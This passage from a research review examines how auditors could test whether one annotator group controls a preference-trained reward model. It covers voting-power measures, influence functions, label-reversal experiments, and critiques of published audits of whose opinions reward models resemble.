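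Abizadeh and Vetta (2022), in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*, regard this as a basic flaw in measures of power that count only decisive votes. They argue that each voter in a 3–0 majority helps cause the result, and their measure gives partial credit for this. For a particular pattern of votes, a voter's score works as follows:

- If she is decisive, she scores 1.
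- If she is on the losing side, she scores 0.
- Otherwise, consider each way in which one voter on the winning side could switch without changing the outcome. Her score is the average of her scores in the resulting patterns.

In the 3–0 vote, any one of the three groups could switch and leave a 2–1 majority for A. The nurses are still in that majority in two of the three cases, and they are decisive in both, so they score 2/3. With five groups and majority rule, each supporter scores 3/4 in a 4–1 vote and 3/5 in a 5–0 vote. Equivalently, the score is the probability that a voter becomes decisive as supporters leave the winning side one at a time, in random order, for as long as that side keeps winning. A voter's overall power is the average of their scores over all patterns of votes, weighted by how likely each pattern is.

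An auditor can imitate this by flipping other groups first. If A still wins after the auditor flips the teachers, flipping the nurses as well makes B win, which reveals a contribution from the nurses that flipping them alone would have missed. With ten groups, there are 1,023 ways to flip one or more of them, so the auditor would have to test a random selection.

Abizadeh and Vetta are right that a group with zero counterfactual influence may still have contributed to the outcome, but this doesn't support the accusation that the nurses dictate. Under majority rule, the nurses, teachers and lawyers all score 2/3 on the unanimous prompt. If the nurses dictated, they would score 1 and the other two groups 0, because the nurses could change the outcome alone and the others could never change it. The model outputs A on that prompt in both cases, so the auditor still has to change labels to find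 out which rule is operating.

The same problem exists within a group. If A wins by 52 votes to 48 with the support of all 20 nurses, removing any one nurse doesn't change the winner, but removing all 20 makes B win by 48 to 32. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, notes that related training examples often have a much larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. An auditor should therefore change the whole group's labels at once.

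### Measuring changes that don't reverse a choice

Counting changed choices also misses shifts in how often the model picks each response. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* measures these by summarizing a model as a single list of numbers, called its impact. If $\alpha$ lists how two responses differ on a set of features, and $\sigma(\alpha^\top\theta)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ picks the first response, the impact is

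$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\alpha\left(\sigma(\alpha^\top\theta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the prompts that users will ask. The impact is therefore how much of each feature the model delivers, compared with choosing by coin flip. Each person has a weight for each feature, and her benefit from the model is the sum of her weights multiplied by the impact.

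Suppose caution is the only feature, and every prompt offers a cautious reply and a blunt one that differ by one unit. All 20 nurses and 50 of the other 80 annotators prefer caution. If the model picks the cautious reply 70 percent of the time, matching the share of votes, its impact is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Without the nurses' labels, it would pick that reply 62.5 percent of the time, for an impact of 0.125. The majority prefers caution either way, but the nurses' labels raise the impact by 0.075. An annotator who gives caution a weight of 2 gains 0.15 from the nurses' participation, and one who gives it a weight of −1 because they dislike it loses 0.075. *Algorithmic Impact* calls these effects on other people participation externalities.

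Flipping the nurses' labels would lower the model's rate of caution from 70 to 50 percent, a drop of 20 points, which equals their share of the labels. *Algorithmic Impact* shows more generally that standard preference training on pooled labels has the same impact as picking one of each prompt's labellers at random and following that person's choice. A group's weight therefore equals its share of the labels, whether the vote on a prompt is lopsided or close.

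This is consistent with the earlier finding that a 20 percent group wins close votes and loses the rest, because the group always shifts the probabilities but changes which response is favoured only on close prompts. An auditor who records only the higher-scoring response sees a winner-take-all vote, and so do users if the developer trains hard enough towards high scores. The result about random labellers assumes that preferences are weighted sums of features and that training prompts resemble the ones users ask. It describes the average over prompts, so the group's weight on any particular prompt may differ.

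With this approach, an auditor can simulate removing annotators without retraining a language model. *Algorithmic Impact* does this for Community Alignment, the large preference dataset described earlier, by estimating the preferences of 2,387 annotators on 15 features and calculating how each person's participation affects the others. The simulation can only include preferences that those 15 features capture.

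### Estimating the effect without retraining

Testing ten groups with five seeds per arm would take at least 105 training runs, even if each group needed only the flipped and random arms and all ten shared the original runs. Influence functions offer a cheaper approximation. They estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $f$ is any quantity the auditor cares about, the influence of the example on $f$ is

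$$I_f(i) = -\nabla f^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i$$

Here $\nabla \ell_i$ is the direction in parameter space that increases the example's loss fastest, and $\nabla f$ is the direction that increases $f$ fastest. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the total loss curves around the trained model, which determines how far the parameters would move. For an audit, $f$ could be the average score gap between the response G prefers and the response the others prefer on contested prompts.

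$H$ is hard to invert because it has a row and a column for every parameter. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, replace the inverse with an approximation that needs only products of gradients, and compress each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 comparisons, the compression took 11.1 hours, and calculating the influences then took 92 seconds. An auditor could reuse the compressed gradients for any number of groups.

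Min and colleagues tested the method on reward models built from Meta's Llama-3-8B language model, with 15,000 comparisons each. They flipped 6.56 percent of the labels in one dataset to favour longer replies, and 4.17 percent in another to favour flattering ones. They then ranked all the labels by their estimated harm to the model's performance on a separate set of good examples. A randomly chosen flipped label ranked above a randomly chosen untouched one about 80 percent of the time for length and 71 percent for flattery, compared with about 60 percent for other methods that score each example. In the unaltered data, human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random ones.

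This shows that influence functions can find suspicious labels, but an audit must estimate a group's total effect, which is harder. Min and colleagues did not compare their estimates with exact influences, because calculating those is infeasible for large language models. The method also depended on the examples used to judge harm. When these came from a different dataset, the 80 percent figure for length fell to 62 percent.

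Adding up the influences of G's labels can also be badly misleading. Training stops where the pulls of all the labels cancel out, so if G's labels pull towards its preferred responses, everyone else's pull equally hard the other way. If the model already fits G's labels as well as possible, their pulls cancel among themselves and G's total is zero, so a dictator would appear to have no influence. *Algorithmic Impact* similarly derives that the effect of giving a labeller more weight is proportional to the difference between her preference and the model's.

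The auditor can avoid this by estimating the effect of reversing labels instead. For Bradley-Terry training, reversing a label changes the gradient of its loss by $\nabla\Delta_i$, where $\Delta_i$ is the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses. This doesn't depend on how well the model already fits the label. With $n$ labels in total and $H$ calculated from the average loss, the estimated change in $f$ is

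$$-\frac{1}{n}\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\sum_{i \in G}\nabla\Delta_i$$

In the simple case of two responses with free scores, we can compare this with the exact answer. Suppose all 20 nurses prefer A, and the auditor reverses their labels.

| Original vote | Vote after the flip | Original score gap | Estimated gap after the flip | Exact gap after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52–48 | 32–68 | 0.08 | −0.72 | −0.75 |
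| 90–10 | 70–30 | 2.20 | −0.03 | 0.85 |

The estimate is good for the close vote. By the same estimate, the nurses could make B win the lopsided vote, but A would still win by 40 votes. The formula uses the score's initial rate of change throughout, and near the extremes a small change in the vote moves the score a long way.

The estimates do correctly identify which score moves further. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) found the same pattern when large groups of examples were removed from real datasets. The estimated effects correlated well with the actual ones but could be far off in size. The paper also shows that the correlation need not always hold. Influence functions are therefore better for choosing which groups to test by retraining than for deciding whether one of them dictates.

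Other data attribution methods, which trace a model's output to its training examples, may give a different ranking. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 language models, covering five tasks. Some methods used gradients, as influence functions do, while others used the model's internal states, text embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) or overlapping words. The researchers tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two training examples another method would rank higher. Random guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy exceeded 75 percent only between methods in the same family. Across families, only word overlap and text embeddings predicted each other with more than 65 percent accuracy.

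Agreement doesn't establish accuracy, and these models had not gone through preference training. But the results leave room for abuse, and Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. An auditor should fix the method in advance and check it against at least a few retrained models. The method must also be able to measure the label's effect. For example, a score based on the words in a prompt and its two responses is unsuitable because it stays the same when the auditor reverses the label.

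### Reversed labels may describe nobody

When nurses label replies, they express tastes, but they also choose the reply with the correct dose over the one with the wrong dose. If the auditor reverses every label, the new labels favor dangerous errors, and the model's response to them may reveal little about how it would respond to nurses who had changed their minds about caution.

*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) addresses a similar problem in reward models that read a user's past choices as part of the input. It reverses some of those choices and measures how often the model's prediction flips. It keeps a reversal only if the dataset's own rules imply that a user with the altered history would clearly have the opposite preference on the new question. An auditor could likewise reverse the nurses' labels only where the replies differ in caution and both are accurate, or replace the nurses'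 labels with those of another real group. Either method would produce fewer but more realistic disputes than reversing every label. The finding would then apply only to that range of changes.

### From the reward model to the model people use

Retraining only the reward model saves money, but the resulting changes may not affect the responses users see, as in the earlier example of a strongly biased starting model.

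Wu tested whether changes in a reward model affect the replies it selects. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 replies and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. When half of the training labels were swapped at random, a reward model trained on the original labels rated the selected replies no better than random picks. The corrupted model's own scores still rose as it had more replies to choose from. So changed labels can affect what users see, at least when a reward model selects the replies. But this procedure leaves the language model unchanged, so it can't show what reinforcement learning would do. To support a claim about a deployed model, the auditor has to repeat the reinforcement learning too, at least with the original labels and with G's flipped.

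Outside auditors can rarely change the labels and retrain, because they would need the individual labels, a record of each annotator's identity and group, and the developer's training code. MultiPref identifies its annotators, but *RE-PO* had to treat the other preference data in its main experiments as the work of a single annotator. An outsider can run the four arms on a public dataset and an open model, but the result applies to that combination of data and training method. Only the developer, or an auditor with the developer's cooperation, can find out whether the nurses control the model that the public uses.

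## What have published audits of preference-trained models established?

Published audits have found that models' choices resemble some groups' opinions more than others', and that models tuned on only one group's ratings behave differently depending on the group. Neither finding shows that a group controls a model trained on pooled labels. Most of the audits measure resemblance, which, like an agreement rate, can be high even for a group that doesn't control the model.

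### Which groups' opinions do reward models resemble?

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models, mostly in 2024, against two sources of human opinion. One was OpinionQA, a set of 493 multiple-choice questions from US polls with answers from 60 demographic groups. The other was PRISM, the conversation dataset described earlier, which also covers 60 groups. Each reward model scored every answer to a question, and Elle converted the scores into shares that add up to 100 percent. A group's alignment with a model is 1 if its members' answers were split in exactly those shares, and 0 if the mismatch is as large as possible.

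The level of alignment depended more on the model than on the group. On PRISM, alignment with all respondents combined ranged from 0.732 for the worst model to 0.930 for the best. But the models ranked the groups in a similar order. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between two models was 0.67, where 1 means an identical order. It was 0.91 among income groups and 0.83 among political parties, but only 0.30 among ethnic groups and 0.05 for citizens versus non-citizens. With two groups, 0.05 means that five of the seven models ranked the same one first. The models aligned best with people from the American South who had less formal education.

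Reward models can rank groups in a consistent order without being biased towards any of them. Elle argues that such an order must reflect a bias, because models with independent preferences would give every group a similar average rank. But suppose every question has two answers, and one group always splits 60–40 while another always splits 80–20. With two answers, alignment is 1 minus the difference between the model's share and the group's. A reward model that scores both answers equally has an alignment of 0.90 with the first group and 0.70 with the second. Seven such models would all rank the groups in the same order, though none of them prefers either answer. Even models with random opinions would tend to produce this order. If a model's share for each answer were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, its average alignment would be 0.74 with the first group and 0.66 with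 the second.

This has happened in audits of language models. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models. The models tended to pick whichever answer was labeled A. When the researchers averaged over different orders of the answers, the models' responses were split almost evenly among the options, regardless of model size or training data. The groups that looked best represented were those whose own answers were closest to an even split. The researchers found the same pattern on surveys that earlier audits had used. They did not test reward models, so their finding is a rival explanation for Elle's ranking but does not refute it.

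Closeness to the majority could also produce a consistent ranking. Reward models that reproduced the opinions of the whole sample would align best with the groups closest to it, so they would all rank the groups in the same order. Elle calculates each model's alignment with all respondents, but does not control for how close each group is to them. An auditor could use the same data to measure each group's distance from everyone outside the group and from an even split, then check whether the models still favour some groups after controlling for both. Groups with more extreme political views were among the worst aligned, as we would expect under either explanation.

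The finding that the model matters more than the group has a similar problem, because the conversion from scores to shares depends on how far apart a model's scores are. A model that scores two answers 0.2 apart gets a 55–45 split, and one that scores them 4 apart gets 98–2. If a group splits 60–40 in favor of the same answer, the first model has an alignment of 0.95 with the group and the second 0.62, although both models prefer the same answer. Some of the difference in alignment between models may therefore come from how widely their scores are spread. Elle acknowledges that preference training depends on how a reward model ranks responses rather than on the absolute scores.

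The study establishes that these seven models' scores resemble some groups' answers more than others', and that the ranking of groups by resemblance is fairly stable. It doesn't report which side the scores match when a group disagrees with the majority of the others, and it can't trace the resemblance to anybody's labels.

### Values that come from the starting model

Pretraining can also make a model resemble a group, as in the earlier case of cautious medical writing, and reward models are normally built from pretrained language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and the others on Google's Gemma. Each model scored single words as answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

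The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", lower. The differences were medium-sized, at about 0.4 standard deviations. In one case, the same developer had trained a reward model on each base with the same preference data. The Llama version ranked "Freedom" highest, while the Gemma version ranked "Love" highest.

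The language models showed the same contrast before any preference training. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both base models, with identical data and settings, and the difference persisted. This intervention is the reverse of the relabelling test because it keeps the labels fixed and changes the starting model. It shows that the choice of base model can affect which values a reward model favours. However, one-word answers are very different from ordinary replies, so the size of the effect on a chatbot's behaviour is uncertain.

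Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, also suspect pretraining, but their evidence is much weaker. They had four small language models (1 to 8 billion parameters) rate posts for hate speech, violence and other kinds of abuse. They then ranked ten demographic groups of human annotators by how close they were to each model.

To measure nearness, the researchers score each human label by how badly it fits the model's prediction, then summarize each annotator by the three quartiles of those scores. They summarize the model using only its "ghost predictions", where it chose a label that no human annotator had chosen. They then compare the model's quartiles with each annotator's and calculate what share of each group falls among the quarter of all annotators nearest the model. A group with no special relation to the model should have about 25 percent of its members there.

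When Lai and colleagues built the model's summary from three other datasets, men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa always came last, with 21 or 22 percent. Women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania came first, with 28 or 29 percent. These results held for all four models, and Lai and colleagues regard this as a robust sign of bias in the text all the models learned from.

But chance could produce a spread this wide. The lowest group had 169 men. If the nearest quarter were a random draw, a group of that size would typically miss 25 percent by about 3.3 points, and the lowest of ten such groups would average about 20 percent. The repetition across models and datasets adds little, because every comparison used the same human annotators and would repeat any accidental imbalance among them. When the researchers built the models' summaries from the dataset those people had labelled, the order of the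 groups changed from model to model. The share of young sub-Saharan men ranged from 13 percent for one Llama model to 27 percent for another, where they were the second-nearest of the ten groups.

Lai and colleagues rule out a shortage of annotators as the reason one group ranked last, since that group was the largest in the pool. They don't check whether it was also the group furthest from the majority. Even with that check, their measure would be hard to interpret, because it ignores which label a person gave to each post. Two annotators can have identical summaries and disagree about every post. A ghost prediction, by definition, matches no annotator's label, so it can't show which group's labels the model follows when groups disagree. The study supports only a tentative claim about how these groups compare on an unusual index of mismatch.

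### Tuning on one group's ratings alone

A stronger design is to change the labels and see how the model changes. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five replies to prompts about gender, scoring toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities on a five-point scale. The researchers then tuned a separate model on each group's ratings, using the same number of ratings for every group in a comparison. They used direct preference optimization, which tunes a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, and repeated each comparison on seven models. They scored the results with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini language model.

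| Groups whose ratings trained the two models | Quality scored | Difference (first minus second) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| White and Black participants | Emotional awareness | 0.046 | 0.001 |
| Women and men | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |

Ali and colleagues report differences of 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points between models tuned on different groups' ratings. The differences were small but unlikely to be due to chance, and they were specific to the quality the raters judged. For example, models tuned on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness.

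A group's labels can change a model trained only on them, but this doesn't show that the group controls a model trained on everyone's labels. Suppose we tune one model on the labels of 20 nurses and another on the labels of the other 80 annotators, and the first turns out more cautious. We would expect this result whether the nurses dominated a model trained on all 100 annotators' labels or were outvoted by the other 80 every time.

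*Algorithmic Impact* derives, under its assumptions, that a group's pull on the average outcome of standard training is proportional to its share of the labels. If that holds here, replacing conservatives' ratings with liberals' in a fifth of a pooled dataset would change emotional awareness by about 0.01 instead of 0.049. Ali and colleagues did not train a pooled model in which only one group's ratings changed, so their data can't confirm this rough estimate.

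The study's outcome also doesn't measure whether a group gets what it wants. Conservative participants rated the same replies more than a quarter higher for emotional awareness than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 percent higher than White participants did. Yet GPT-4o-mini gave lower emotional awareness scores to the models tuned on conservative and Black participants' ratings. Testing whether the liberal-tuned model serves liberals better would require asking liberals to compare its replies with the conservative-tuned model's.

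Another of their experiments suggests that how a developer combines ratings can matter more than whose ratings they are. Tuning on every individual toxicity rating lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with an untuned model. Averaging the ratings of each reply gave almost the same reduction, 0.229, but taking the majority vote gave only 0.158. The 0.084 difference between using every rating and using majority votes is more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings. Averaging and majority voting both leave one label per reply, so the number of labels can't easily explain why averaging did better. Unlike a majority vote, an average preserves some information about the people who were outvoted.

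### Confident choices on contested pairs

Some audits look directly at disagreement, which brings them closer to the test on contested prompts. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual annotations behind two public datasets previously released with only combined labels. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of responses, and they clearly disagreed on about 39 percent of the pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people compared each pair, and they clearly disagreed on 24 percent. Most of the disputes were about matters such as length, format or how to read a vague request, rather than about errors.

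The researchers tested whether reward models recognize such disputes. If they did, the score gap would usually be smaller for a pair of responses on which annotators strongly disagreed than for a pair on which they agreed. When the researchers used the gaps from ordinary reward models to guess which of two pairs was disputed, they were right only 40 to 49 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The models separated the responses about as strongly when people disagreed as when they agreed, and in some cases slightly more strongly. This was true even of models trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's.

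Language models acting as judges behaved similarly. On MultiPref, a judge declared a winner about as often when annotators disagreed (73.8 percent of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1 percent).

A large gap between two responses' scores isn't enough to show that one group's preferences override everyone else's, because the gap is the same size whichever response is ahead. If nurses prefer A and most others prefer B, a gap of two points could mean that the model strongly favors the nurses' choice or that it strongly favors the one most others prefer. To tell which, an auditor needs to know which response scored higher and who voted for it.

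Who dissents also matters. Suppose four annotators judge 100 pairs, each is outvoted three to one on 25 of them, and the model always follows the majority with complete confidence. No annotator dominates, since the model sides with each of them on 75 pairs. Now suppose one annotator is outvoted on all 100 pairs and the model always sides with that person. The gaps could be identical in the two cases. Zhang and colleagues did not sort the annotators into groups, so their results are consistent with either case.

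The judge did show one systematic preference. When one response complied with a request, the other refused, and the annotators disagreed about which was better, the judge chose the compliant response 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent. An auditor could build on this by finding out which annotators tended to prefer compliance. Even then, the judge might favor compliance without having learned to do so from those annotators' labels.

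Later studies have not filled this gap. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* had GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, answer contentious survey questions as a member of various subgroups. The more divided people were on a question, the more subgroups there were whose answers the model failed to reproduce, and on the most divisive questions it failed for nearly all of them. This does not support the idea that one of those subgroups dominates. But the study sorts questions by how much people disagreed rather than by who disagreed with whom, and a model's attempt to imitate a group is poor evidence of its own preferences.

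*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* found that training a hate-speech classifier on majority labels made it overconfident on posts that people disagreed about. The paper hypothesizes that reward models may have the same fault and proposes testing them directly as a next step.

Zhang and colleagues also built reward models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. The best model picked out the disputed pair 62 percent of the time on MultiPref and 65 percent on HelpSteer2. A developer could use such a model to find contested prompts cheaply, though people from each group would still have to label them.

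### The missing experiment

Researchers have changed some labels in a pooled dataset and retrained models on the result. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed 20 percent of the labels in one preference dataset and 25 percent in another, choosing those that a model's scores contradicted. Language models tuned on the altered labels improved more than those tuned on the originals. Min and colleagues reversed labels that their influence functions had flagged as harmful, and the retrained reward models became up to 14 percent more accurate on one test and up to 16 percent on another. Both teams were trying to correct bad labels, and neither used group membership to choose which labels to reverse.

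| Study | What the researchers changed | What they kept fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues | The starting model | All the labels |
| Ali and colleagues | All the labels, from one group's to another's | The starting model and the number of ratings |
| *RLTHF* | Labels that a model's scores contradicted | The other labels |
| Min and colleagues | Labels that appeared to harm the model | The other labels |

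A test of whether one group controls a model's choices would change that group's labels and leave every other group's unchanged. Two searches of a preprint archive for work since 2025 found no audit that does this, and none that reports the model's choices separately for each way the groups can split over which answer they prefer. Such an audit may have been published elsewhere, but the best-known results on whose preferences models reflect do not come from either kind of test.

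Ali and colleagues have the data for a first attempt, since they know each rater's politics, ethnicity and gender for 5,475 toxicity ratings. They could pool all the ratings and run the four-arm test described earlier, with conservatives as the group under test. Each reply has only about three raters, too few to establish how the groups divided on it, but the relabelling test doesn't need a separate verdict from each group on every prompt.
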